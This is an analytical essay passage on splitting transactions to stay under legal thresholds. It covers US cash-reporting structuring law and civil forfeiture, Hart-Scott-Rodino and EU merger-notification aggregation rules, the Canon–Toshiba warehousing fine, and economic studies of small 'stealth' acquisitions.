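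The First Circuit threw out his conviction in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985). The Act allowed the Treasury to demand reports from the bank and from anyone else involved in a transaction, but the Treasury had required them only from banks. The judges found nothing in the Act or the regulations that barred a customer from splitting his transactions or required him to tell the bank. The government's auditor had told Congress the same thing in 1981. The Treasury had known about the gap since 1975 but did not close it when it revised the regulations in 1980. The judges reasoned that the government should state any duty on customers in plain language before sending anyone to prison for breaching it.

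Judge Bailey Aldrich agreed with the result but thought 13 November was different, because the three cheques Anzalone bought that day came to $25,500. In his view the bank already had to file a report, and a customer who went to different tellers and branches might reasonably expect that he was hiding something. On the other days the bank had no duty to report, and Anzalone had only avoided creating one. Aldrich found it absurd that a man could go to jail for buying one $8,500 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday instead of both on Monday.

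Other courts disagreed about such customers. A Justice Department brief lists four appeals courts that allowed prosecutors to use general laws against concealment or against causing someone else to commit an offence, and four, including the First Circuit, that did not. Some of the convictions had unusual facts. In one case, a bank's chairman had divided $45,000 into five bundles of $9,000 for a drug operation, and in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983) the buyer of 21 cheques had used false names. In 1987 the Fourth Circuit decided a case on Aldrich's side of the line, upholding the prosecution of a man who deposited more than $10,000 a day but spread the deposits among tellers and branches.

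The First Circuit seems right about what the law then said. But its reading made the report almost voluntary for anyone who could spread transactions over a week, as the prosecutor had complained to the jury. In 1986 Congress made structuring a crime. It banned anyone from causing a bank to omit or falsify a report, or structuring transactions, for the purpose of evading the reporting rules. A Senate report on the bill gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two cashier's cheques for $9,000, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will report it. That person could face prosecution although neither purchase is reportable. Someone who did the same for another reason could not, nor could someone who divided $2,000 into four deposits of $500, since $2,000 would not have needed a report anyway.

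### A gambling debt and a limousine

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. At some of them he and his wife asked for a cheque each, but cancelled when staff told them the bank would have to file a report. He eventually bought cheques for $9,500, each from a different bank, and paid off $76,000 of the debt. The government never claimed that he had obtained the cash unlawfully.

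Ratzlaf admitted that he had known about the banks' duty and had meant to avoid it, but said he had not known that avoiding it was a crime. The 1986 offence had no penalty of its own and relied on an older clause that punished anyone "willfully violating" the Act. The trial judge told the jury that it did not matter whether Ratzlaf knew he was breaking the law, and the jury convicted him.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed a structuring conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the offence already required a purpose of evading the report, so the word "willfully" had to add a further requirement. She concluded that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

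Ginsburg rejected the government's argument that structuring is so plainly wrong that anyone who does it must have a bad purpose. She described a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once a week, for fear that a report would prompt a tax audit. Other people might fear that reports would attract burglars, or might want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. American law also often permits splitting. In 1873 the Court accepted that a man who owed $20 could avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more by paying with two $10 cheques. In the 1990s people could give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without having to report a taxable gift.

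Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, answered that Congress expects people to plan around the many categories and thresholds in tax law, and that doing so does not defeat the tax. Evading a cash report, by contrast, deprives the government of the information the rule exists to collect. He added that nine appeals courts, besides the one that had upheld Ratzlaf's conviction, had not required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. He also predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, which the majority doubted because juries can infer what a defendant knew from his conduct.

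Blackmun's distinction is good, but it doesn't fit the stamp duty very well, since Congress presumably did not want people to split a payment between two cheques. Ginsburg's stronger point was about fair warning. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell customers about the ban on structuring, and it dropped the idea the next year. A customer could therefore learn of the report from a teller and never hear that avoiding it was a crime. But a test of legal knowledge gives bad results, because it would acquit a drug courier who had never heard of the offence and convict a shopkeeper who had read about it in a newspaper.

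Congress sided with Blackmun on 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision, by giving structuring its own penalty clause. The clause omits the word "willfully" and applies to anyone who violates the section.

### What the government must prove today

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who audits the tax authorities, sets out the present test in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The government must show that a person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. It need not show that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the person was also breaking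 another law or took part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

Even under the stricter standard of 1994, a defendant did not need a sinister motive to be guilty. In *United States v. Tipton*, one of two people who had helped a family buy $80,000 worth of cashier's cheques argued that prosecutors had to prove a nefarious purpose. The judges ruled that it was enough that the two had known about the plan to avoid the reports and known that it was unlawful. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a trial over two transactions on a single day, in which prosecutors never alleged that the money came from crime.

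Suppose a shop takes in about $45,000 in cash a week. The owner's insurer covers no more than $9,000 in the till or on the way to the bank, and nothing left in the shop overnight, so she deposits $9,000 every weekday instead of $45,000 on Friday. Her deposits look exactly like those of someone trying to hide $45,000, and she probably knows about the report, because a teller mentioned it years ago. But she would make the same five deposits if the Bank Secrecy Act did not exist. She commits no crime because she isn't trying to evade the report.

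Her behaviour on an unusual day is the best evidence of this. Suppose she takes $14,000 on a busy day. If insurance is her only concern, she will take $9,000 to the bank at lunchtime and $5,000 before it closes. The bank will add the two deposits together and file a report, and she won't mind. If she leaves $5,000 in the till overnight to keep the day's deposits at $9,000, that money is uninsured, so insurance cannot be her reason for holding it back. A prosecutor would also ask when she bought the policy and whether her deposits changed if the insurer later raised the limit.

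Fear of theft can also lead to the opposite result. The insured shop owner carries less cash because she fears robbery. In one of Ginsburg's examples, a depositor fears that the bank's report will tip off burglars, so he acts to prevent the report, which is the purpose the law forbids. The appeals court for Pennsylvania was more sympathetic in 1992, in a dispute over a large cash gift from an eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars at home. It thought a jury might accept privacy and the fear of burglary as legitimate reasons for keeping deposits small. Under the law since 1994, Ginsburg's business owner who fears an audit clearly commits a crime if she splits her deposits to keep the tax authorities from receiving a report, even if she has paid all her tax.

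Mixed motives are harder to judge. The shop owner may have started splitting deposits because of her insurance policy and later become pleased that no reports go out. The three elements do not settle how much a forbidden motive must contribute. It seems fairest to ask whether she would have split the money without that motive, but that question is hypothetical.

Her bank has to make a similar judgement with less information. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on conduct that might indicate money laundering or other crimes, including structuring. For years they were unsure how closely to watch small deposits. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) is a reply to an institution that had asked how far it had to monitor customers' cash over several days. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued joint guidance that transactions at or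 near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A bank must file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the cash report. Under that guidance, the shop owner's deposits alone would not require a report, but they would if she told the teller she wanted to "stay under".

### Seizing money from lawful businesses

Prosecutors must prove all this to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, but the government can also take the money through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself. There it needs only to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and it can seize the money at the outset on probable cause. Forfeiture had never required proof of wilfulness, even under the 1986 law, so the protection Ratzlaf won would not have helped people who faced only a civil case.

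TIGTA's auditors examined how criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used this power. They drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in the financial years 2012 to 2014 in which agents had made civil seizures mainly for structuring. They excluded five that did not belong in the sample and 23 in which they could not tell where the money had come from, leaving 278. In 252 of those, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was involved in any illegal activity other than the alleged structuring. Of the 252 cases, 210 concerned businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

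The auditors used "legal source" for cases in which they found no sign of a crime, which is weaker than proof that there was none. They thought that the pattern of deposits in many cases was compelling and might indicate tax avoidance, and they criticised the investigators for generally not passing cases to the IRS staff who audit tax returns. The owners may also have structured in the full legal sense, since some probably wanted to avoid the reports for reasons like those of Ginsburg's business owner. The 91% figure therefore shows that a programme meant to disrupt criminal enterprises was mostly taking money from people whom nobody had linked to one, but it does not show that agents broke the law.

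The auditors' findings about procedure are more damaging. Agents usually relied on the pattern of transactions to justify a seizure and interviewed the owners afterwards, generally on the same day, before the owners knew that the money was gone. The owners' answers then supplied the proof of knowledge and intent, so an owner who truthfully said she knew that banks report cash above $10,000 had helped to prove the case against her. Agents told people of their rights, such as the right to remain silent, in only five of 229 interviews. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered them.

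In 37 investigations, the government also appeared to have offered not to prosecute in exchange for settling the forfeiture case. Only one owner in the 252 cases got a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

The agencies involved also had a financial interest in forfeitures. State, local and other federal bodies that helped an investigation could ask for up to 80% of what it brought in. Civil structuring seizures from the previous four financial years had put $57.5 million into the Treasury's forfeiture fund by September 2015, and $25.3 million of that had gone to these partners. The auditors did not find that this money caused the bad seizures, which would be hard to prove. But the arrangement gave agencies little reason to pursue a long case against a drug ring rather than a quick one against a restaurant.

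In October 2014, the month The New York Times published a critical article, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources solely because of structuring, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 financial year to 22 in the next. The IRS later wrote to owners who had lost money to seizures since October 2009 and invited them to ask for it back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time it replied to the auditors. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, Richard Weber, who ran the criminal investigators, maintained that they had never violated the structuring and forfeiture laws. His claim has some support in the wording of the statute.

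Congress turned the new policy into law in section 1201 of the Taxpayer First Act, which President Trump signed in July 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came "from an illegal source" or if the owner structured it to conceal another crime, according to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*. The IRS must notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can ask for a prompt court hearing on whether there was probable cause.

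The condition is a better test than Ratzlaf's because it concerns the harm that the reports exist to detect, rather than whether the owner knew that splitting deposits was illegal. But it restricts only IRS seizures. The Justice Department limited its own forfeitures in 2015 through a policy that a later attorney general could withdraw. The crime is unchanged, so an owner who deposits legally earned cash may be safe from an IRS seizure and still be prosecuted for the same deposits.

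### What happens when the threshold moves

The Treasury has never raised the $10,000 threshold, which in 1970 was worth more than $80,000 in today's money. A shop that took $1,500 a day in cash then would take over $12,000 a day now for the same sales, so its ordinary deposits would need reports. Inflation has therefore steadily lowered the threshold in real terms, without any official having to defend the change. When Congress amended the Act in 2021, it remarked that the system still relied on individual reports designed for the technology of earlier decades, as FinCEN (2026) notes in its proposal to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes.

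That proposal, published in April 2026, would tell banks to focus on serious risks but would not change the threshold. In July, members of Congress from both parties pressed Andrea Gacki, FinCEN's director, to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on banks. She replied that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports, according to Roland (2026), *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*.

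Near the Mexican border, the government has instead required reports on much smaller sums. The Act lets the Treasury order extra reports from businesses in a particular area, and FinCEN has used this power on money services businesses, such as firms that cash cheques or send money abroad. An order that took effect on 7 March 2026 covered cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in listed counties and postal districts. PRIA's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* (2026) explains that the businesses had to check each customer's identity and could not simply write "known customer" on the form. The order was set to end on 2 September 2026, though FinCEN can renew such orders.

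How the threshold affects splitting depends partly on how many pieces a person needs. For example, someone might have $45,000 in cash and want no reports filed. The $30,000 and $80,000 figures below are only for illustration.

| Transactions that need a report | Fewest transactions that avoid one |
|---|---|
| $1,000 or more | 46 |
| More than $10,000 | 5 |
| More than $30,000 | 2 |
| More than $80,000 | 1 |

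Raising the threshold to $30,000 would free most of the shops and restaurants in TIGTA's sample from worry about their deposits, and banks would have fewer forms to file. But it would also make splitting easier for people who still want to do it. A bank's software can spot the pattern in five deposits of $9,000 in a week, but the same $45,000 split into two deposits of $22,500 would look like ordinary business. With an $80,000 threshold, the person could deposit it all at once, so there would be no structuring and no report. The government would then depend on banks to notice something odd about the customer, which is roughly what the April proposal asks them to do for the more serious risks.

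Lowering the threshold to $1,000 makes it laborious to hide $45,000, which takes 46 visits or a team of helpers, and each visit adds a fee and a chance that a clerk will become suspicious. It does much less to stop someone with $1,200, who can send $900 from one shop and $300 from another for one extra fee. The temptation to split is again greatest just above the threshold, and far more people handle $1,200 in cash than $12,000, many of them to send wages home. The structuring offence also covers reports required by these orders, so a worker who knows about the order and divides $1,200 to keep his name off a form commits the offence Ratzlaf was charged with. Each reduction in the threshold therefore brings in more reports and also exposes more people with small, honest sums to a criminal charge.

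## Merger notification: adding new purchases to earlier ones

Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer counts any shares in the other company that it bought years earlier to determine whether it must notify the competition authorities before closing a deal. This total doesn't reset, unlike a bank's count of a customer's cash, which goes back to zero every business day.

Companies must notify the authorities before a merger closes because mergers are hard to undo. Before 1976 the authorities often sued after closing, and if they won, a judge had to separate two companies that had already sold plants and combined their staff. Now both companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering cash directly to shareholders. If officials ask for more documents during that period, they can extend it until 30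 days after they receive them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the authorities can still sue after the waiting period ends. A company that fails to notify owes a penalty for each day of the violation. Congress set the penalty at up to $10,000 a day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum above $50,000.

### What the buyer will hold

Since 17 February 2026 the threshold for the buyer's total holding has been $133.9 million, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). Suppose a company owns $100 million of shares in a listed toolmaker and wants to buy $40 million more. The new purchase alone is far below the threshold, but the company would hold $140 million in total, so it must notify and wait. If it bought only $30 million more, it would hold $130 million and could go ahead at once.

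Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the duty to notify applies only if the companies are large enough. Generally, one must have annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, their size doesn't matter.

The buyer values listed shares it already owns at their market price, not at what it paid. If its $100 million holding has fallen to $90 million, it can buy $40 million more without notifying. If the holding has risen to $133 million, buying even $1 million more requires notification. An owner who buys nothing while the shares rise to $200 million does not have to notify, because the Act applies only to acquisitions.

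A buyer can't avoid this rule by splitting a purchase. A company that buys $9 million of the toolmaker's shares every day passes the threshold on the fifteenth day, whereas someone who deposits $9,000 in cash every day never triggers a bank report. Waiting a year between purchases or buying from a hundred different shareholders makes no difference, because all the shares are in the same company. The buyer's reason for buying in small amounts doesn't matter either.

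After notifying once, a buyer can usually keep buying a company's shares for five years without notifying again, until its holding reaches the next of a few fixed levels. These are currently $267.8 million, $1.339 billion, 25% of the company if that stake is worth more than $2.678 billion, and 50%. Once the buyer has half the voting shares, further purchases are exempt. The Act also exempts people who buy solely as an investment and hold no more than 10% of the company, whatever the stake is worth.

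Assets, such as factories or patents, follow a different rule. The buyer adds an earlier asset purchase to a new one only if both come from the same seller and the earlier one was completed, or agreed and still pending, within the previous 180 days. The earlier deal must also not have required notification, and if it has closed, the buyer must still hold the assets. The rule's examples, in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, use pairs of $45 million purchases because the threshold was $50 million when Congress last rewrote it in 2000.

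The table uses today's threshold and assumes that both companies are large enough. An FTC overview sets out the same principles for mixed purchases. The two purchases in each row are separate deals. A buyer that takes shares and assets from one seller in a single transaction always adds them together.

| What the buyer already has | What it now wants from the same company | Total that counts | Must it notify? |
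|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million of shares, bought five years ago | $40 million of shares | $140 million | Yes |
| $80 million of assets, bought four months ago | $80 million of assets | $160 million | Yes |
| $80 million of assets, bought eight months ago | $80 million of assets | $80 million | No |
| $80 million of assets, bought four months ago and since resold | $80 million of assets | $80 million | No |
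| $80 million of shares, bought four months ago | $80 million of assets | $160 million | Yes |
| $80 million of assets, bought four months ago | $80 million of shares | $80 million | No |

The last two rows contain the same purchases in the opposite order. Treating them differently makes some sense, because a buyer who bought shares years ago still holds part of the toolmaker, while a factory bought from the toolmaker is no longer part of it. The 180-day rule makes an exception for one asset purchase after another, but not for shares bought after assets. A well-advised buyer can therefore sometimes avoid notifying by choosing which to buy first.

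Waiting out the 180 days is not worthwhile for most buyers. Notifying a deal of this size requires a $35,000 fee, some legal work and a month's delay, while avoiding notification means postponing the second purchase for half a year. Waiting mainly benefits buyers who expect the authorities to object, and the authorities most need to review those buyers' deals.

### Five contracts on five days

The ordinary rules for adding up purchases have another gap. If a buyer takes full control of a company and later buys something else from the same seller, the first purchase doesn't count toward the total, because that company no longer belongs to the seller. So a group with many subsidiaries could sell them to the same buyer one at a time, and each sale would be measured against the threshold separately.

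The FTC closes this gap with a general rule against avoidance, reproduced in LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance*. Officials disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. In one of the rule's examples, a buyer agrees to pay more than $50 million, then the threshold, for a chain of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company with the same owner. The parties sign five contracts for $12 million each, covering four stores apiece, and close them on five successive days. None of the five sales would need a notification alone. Because the only apparent purpose of the five contracts is to avoid the Act, officials treat them as one sale.

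In the other example, two companies plan to put more than $50 million each into a joint venture, which they would normally have to notify. Instead, one sets up a shell company with $3,000 in assets and sells half of it to the other for $1,500, far too little to require notification. Each then pays more than $50 million into the shell for extra shares. That second step would be exempt because each company already owns half of the shell and its percentage doesn't change. Under the rule, officials ignore the $1,500 sale and treat the whole sequence as the creation of a joint venture.

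The avoidance rule resembles the step-transaction doctrine, since officials look past the form of the steps to the underlying deal. But, like the law on structuring, it depends on a purpose of avoiding a duty, so it has the same weakness when a pattern has two possible explanations. If the hardware buyer's bank released its loan in five instalments, five contracts might be the natural way to arrange the purchase. Sales on successive days are strong evidence of a single deal, but if they were eight months apart, officials would have to rely on emails and board papers. Even in routine advice to a lawyer on how to value a holding of listed shares, FTC (2024) staff confirmed the usual method provided that the avoidance rule did not apply.

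### Europe's two-year rule

The European Union's Merger Regulation covers "concentrations", which are lasting changes in who controls a business. Companies must notify the European Commission of a concentration that meets either of two turnover tests, and they may not carry it out until the Commission clears it. The main test is met if the companies together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million. The second test has lower thresholds for companies active in several member states.

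When a company sells only part of its business, only the turnover of that part counts on the seller's side, because the buyer acquires nothing else. On its own, this rule would let a seller transfer a large business in parts that each fall below the threshold. The Regulation therefore treats transactions between the same buyer and seller within two years as a single concentration, which arises on the date of the last one.

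Suppose a large buyer acquires three divisions from one seller at intervals of eight months, and each division has a turnover of €100 million in the EU. The first two add up to €200 million, so under the main test the buyer needn't notify either. The third brings the total to €300 million, and the buyer must then notify all three, including the two it already owns. The companies' motives are irrelevant, and the divisions need not be in the same industry. The earlier purchases themselves come under review in Europe, whereas under the American rule for assets they only help to decide whether the new purchase is big enough to notify.

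EU law also combines deals that depend on one another, even outside the two-year rule. According to *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon* (General Court of the European Union, 2022), the Commission considers whether the companies would have been willing to make each deal on its own, or whether each was only part of a larger operation. The independent utility test in road cases and the interdependence test in tax use the same idea.

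### Canon, Toshiba and an €800 purchase

In early 2016 the Japanese conglomerate Toshiba was short of cash after an accounting scandal and needed new capital on its books by 31 March, the end of its financial year. In March it agreed to sell Toshiba Medical Systems, which made medical scanners, to Canon, the camera and printer company. But Canon had to notify authorities in several jurisdictions before it could take over, and getting their clearance in time would have been difficult, if not impossible, according to Clifford Chance's *EU General Court Upholds Canon's Gun Jumping Fine for "Warehousing" Transaction* (2022).

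The companies therefore split the purchase. On 17 March a newly created company, MS Holding, bought the medical company's voting shares for about €800. On the same day Canon paid about €5.28 billion, the full price of the business, for one non-voting share, worth about €40, and options to buy the voting shares later. Toshiba had been paid and no longer owned the business, but Canon did not control it on paper because it held no votes.

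Canon notified the European Commission in August, and the Commission cleared the merger in September. On 19 December, once it had the clearances it needed, Canon used its options and became the sole owner. Deal lawyers call this arrangement warehousing, because an interim buyer holds the business until the final buyer is allowed to own it.

The Regulation exempts some temporary purchases by financial institutions, such as a bank that intends to resell the shares, and this had made interim buyers attractive. But in a 2008 notice, according to an article on Mondaq, the Commission had warned companies that it would treat a transfer to an interim buyer acting for the final buyer as the first step of a single concentration.

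The Commission had received an anonymous complaint in March 2016 and investigated the structure while it reviewed the merger. On 27 June 2019 it fined Canon €14 million for failing to notify in time and another €14 million for carrying out part of the merger before clearance. In the United States, Canon and Toshiba had agreed earlier that month to pay $2.5 million each to settle the Justice Department's claim that they had used MS Holding to avoid the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. China fined Canon 300,000 yuan, and Japan's competition authority criticised the arrangement but imposed no fine.

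Canon asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to cancel the European fines. It mainly argued that the March transaction gave it no control over the medical company, so it had not carried out a merger. The judges answered that companies begin to carry out a merger before control passes if anything they do before clearance helps, even partly, to bring about the change of control, whether legally or in practice.

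Canon also argued that nobody had obstructed the Commission's review, since Canon took control only after receiving the clearances. In its view, companies could not partly carry out a merger unless the buyer had gained partial control. The court rejected the idea of partial control and held that a buyer either has decisive influence over a company or doesn't. It added that a review is effective only if it takes place before the companies carry out any part of the merger.

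Finally, Canon denied that the March transaction was part of the change of control. The judges pointed out that Toshiba needed the two-step plan to give up the business and collect an irreversible payment before the end of the month. On 17 March Canon also gained the sole power to decide who would end up owning the medical company. The court dismissed the case in full on 18 May 2022. Linklaters' *Are you standing still?* expected Canon to appeal, but the higher court, the Court of Justice, does not seem to have given a judgment. In November 2023 that court largely upheld larger fines on the telecommunications group Altice for carrying out a merger too early. It also confirmed that a company can be fined once for not notifying and again for not waiting.

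Canon's second argument has some force. The authorities cleared the merger, and the General Court relied on Canon's power to choose the final owner. It did not find that Canon had interfered in running the business. If the Commission had refused, Canon could presumably have sold its options to someone else and borne any loss. But the medical company could not have gone back to Toshiba, which had left for good. That resembles the two finished ends of the San Antonio expressway. Officials still had a choice in August, but Toshiba's exit in March had already removed one possible outcome. In the meantime, the business belonged to a shell that had paid €800 for it, while Canon had €5.28 billion at stake.

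The ruling sets a boundary that is hard to apply. Control is fairly easy to recognise, but many things a buyer does before clearance, such as lending the target money or agreeing how it will be run, might contribute to a change of control. In a memo excerpted in *Antitrust* (2022) on the DealLawyers.com blog, the law firm Wilson Sonsini objects that the judges have in effect extended the duty to notify beyond the transfer of control, which is easier to measure. The judges did exclude steps that have no direct functional link with the merger, but businesses will have to guess which steps those are.

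Toshiba urgently needed money, and the law already let a buyer ask the Commission for permission to go ahead before clearance. In *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million*, Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022) interpret the judgment as meaning that structures like Canon's are unlawful without that permission. It is unclear whether the Commission would have agreed within two weeks.

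The fines were also small. The European total was about 0.5% of the purchase price, and a company might well accept that if paying quickly was the only way to win a €5 billion business. Malay Mail (2022) reported that the maximum is much higher, at 10% of a company's turnover, so a buyer who copied Canon now could not count on a fine that small.

### Purchases from different sellers

MS Holding's purchase was easy to connect with Canon's because both involved the same business. The American and European rules also work well when one buyer buys parts of one company in several steps or deals repeatedly with one seller. They generally don't add up purchases of different companies from different sellers.

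Suppose a company buys six regional laundry firms from six families over two years, at $50 million each, a series of purchases that lawyers call a roll-up. It spends $300 million, more than twice the American threshold, and never has to notify anyone. If one family had owned all six firms and sold them together, the buyer would have had to notify, provided the companies were large enough. The rule against avoidance doesn't apply, because each family sold the only firm it had and nobody divided a larger deal. The European two-year rule covers only purchases between the same parties. The Commission might join the six deals if each depended on the others, but this buyer would have been happy to buy any one of the firms alone.

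The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act adds up a buyer's holdings in each company, but not its purchases of separate companies in the same market. The British stamp duty rule on linked purchases similarly leaves out purchases from unrelated sellers. That suits a tax on deals, but it is harder to defend in merger law, which exists to protect customers from buyers who gain too much of a market. A hotel is worse off when one buyer combines six competing laundries, whether or not the sellers were related.

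This is because a company can count its shares in the toolmaker from its own records. Deciding which firms compete with each other can take economists months, and the company needs to know whether it must notify before that work starts.

Since 1 January 2026, companies in Australia have had to notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission of larger acquisitions before closing. As part of the test, a buyer adds the target's Australian turnover to that of other businesses it has bought in the past three years, from any seller, if they mainly supply the same or substitutable goods or services. If the buyer and target together have Australian turnover of at least A$200 million, the buyer must notify once the combined turnover of these purchases reaches A$50 million. For buyer groups with at least A$500 million, the threshold is A$10 million. Purchases of businesses with turnover below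 A$2 million don't count.

A group with A$300 million of turnover could therefore buy two laundries with turnover of A$20 million each without notifying either purchase. If it bought a third laundry of the same size within three years, the total would reach A$60 million and the group would have to notify that purchase. The competition authority could then consider the combined effect of all three.

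The Australian rule ignores geography when it compares businesses, which avoids arguments about local markets and makes the rule easier to apply. But it also adds up laundries in Perth and Sydney, which are too far apart to compete for the same hotels. The rule also misses some series of purchases. A buyer can avoid it by spacing purchases over more than three years, and one that buys only very small firms can keep buying indefinitely. The burden also falls unevenly, as it did on the eleventh factory on the river. The first two families sell their laundries without delay, but the third has to wait for clearance, and may lose its buyer, because of two sales in which it had no part.

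## Long series of small company purchases

If the six laundries were the only firms washing linen for the region's hotels, their buyer ends up with a monopoly. No rule on linked deals makes it notify anyone, because the sellers are unrelated and no purchase depends on another. This holds even if the buyer planned from the first day to own every laundry in the region and told its investors so, because planning to dominate a market is different from planning to avoid a notification.

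The purchases could still be illegal. The Clayton Act forbids any acquisition that may substantially lessen competition, and the authorities can sue over a deal of any size, before or after it closes, though in practice they have to hear about it first. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that the exemption for small deals rests on the assumption that they are unlikely to harm competition. Several economists have tested that assumption.

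### What companies did when the threshold rose

In 2001 an amendment raised the notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million and removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares a buyer acquired, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used this change as a natural experiment. He compared deals that the amendment newly exempted with larger deals that required notification both before and after it. A booming economy should have increased the number of deals in both groups, so a difference in how the groups changed points to the amendment as the cause.

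Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. Lower fees and less paperwork are a less likely explanation, because they would have encouraged mergers between non-competitors too, whereas scrutiny matters most to competitors.

The study shows how companies behaved as a group, but not what any particular buyer intended. Some buyers may have waited for the exemption, and others may have gone ahead with a $30 million purchase that their lawyers would have advised against a year earlier. Neither group would have needed to split a purchase.

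The study also doesn't show that customers were worse off, an objection Stapp (2019) raised in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Studies of this kind usually treat companies as competitors if they share an industry code, so two bakeries in distant towns may count as competitors although no customer could choose between them. Even a merger between real competitors may lower costs enough to outweigh the harm from weaker competition.

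Defenders of the threshold can also argue that officials seldom worry about the smallest deals companies report, so they might worry even less about the smaller ones that go unreported. In the 2025 financial year the authorities received notifications of about 2,000 transactions and opened 41 in-depth investigations, only four of them into deals of $300 million or less, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. But Wollmann's result weakens this argument. Companies that expect scrutiny don't propose the worst deals, so the small deals that are reported may be unusually harmless.

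### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann later looked directly for harm in the dialysis industry. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients usually have it three times a week, so they seldom travel far, and each town is nearly a separate market. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets the price for most patients, so clinics compete mainly on quality.

*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) compares clinic sales that companies had to report with clinic sales that were exempt. The data cover more than 4,000 sales, about half of them reported, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann teaches. Whether a sale is exempt depends on the size of the whole deal, not on its effect in any one town. A buyer must report the purchase of a national chain but not the purchase of one clinic from a local doctor, though either can leave all of a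 town's clinics with a single owner.

Officials policed reported dialysis mergers effectively, but those exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement. Where enforcement preserved competition, fewer patients were hospitalized and fewer died. Wollmann then modeled how clinics compete on quality to estimate what would have happened without any exemption. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced roughly $2 billion in benefits and cost $10 million.

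The $2 billion figure depends on the model and the value assigned to health, but even a tenth of it would be far larger than the cost. The cause of the harm is less certain. In a 2020 study of more than 1,200 purchases of independent clinics by large chains, Paul Eliason and three other economists also found that patients did worse afterwards, but concluded that greater market power could not explain it. The chains had brought in their own practices, such as replacing nurses with less skilled technicians. Merger review would do less to prevent that kind of harm, since a chain can bring the same practices to a town where it owns nothing else.

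The dialysis results also don't show whether buyers intended to avoid the threshold. A doctor who sells her only clinic is exempt because she has just one to sell, and a chain that buys forty such clinics may never have thought about the threshold. In a later article, Chicago Booth called it an open question whether small mergers do as much harm in other industries.

### Deals priced just under the threshold

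Intent is easier to study close to the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, counted the mergers valued just below it and found about 40% more than expected. They assumed that without a legal threshold, the number of deals would change smoothly with deal value. If the smooth pattern predicts 100 deals in a narrow band and there are 140, about 40 are probably there because of the threshold, though nobody can tell which ones.

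In some of the 40 deals, the buyer may have left out a warehouse and really bought less. But these deals also tend to have contract terms that leave room to state a lower value. The working-paper version of *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* lists payments that depend on later events, extra benefits for the target's managers, such as jobs after the sale, and extended insurance for its directors. A buyer might pay $125 million now and promise $20 million more if sales reach a set level, which gives the parties some freedom in deciding what the promise is worth. Such terms also have ordinary uses, since they help a buyer and seller who disagree about the future. The combination of these terms with the crowding below the threshold suggests manipulation.

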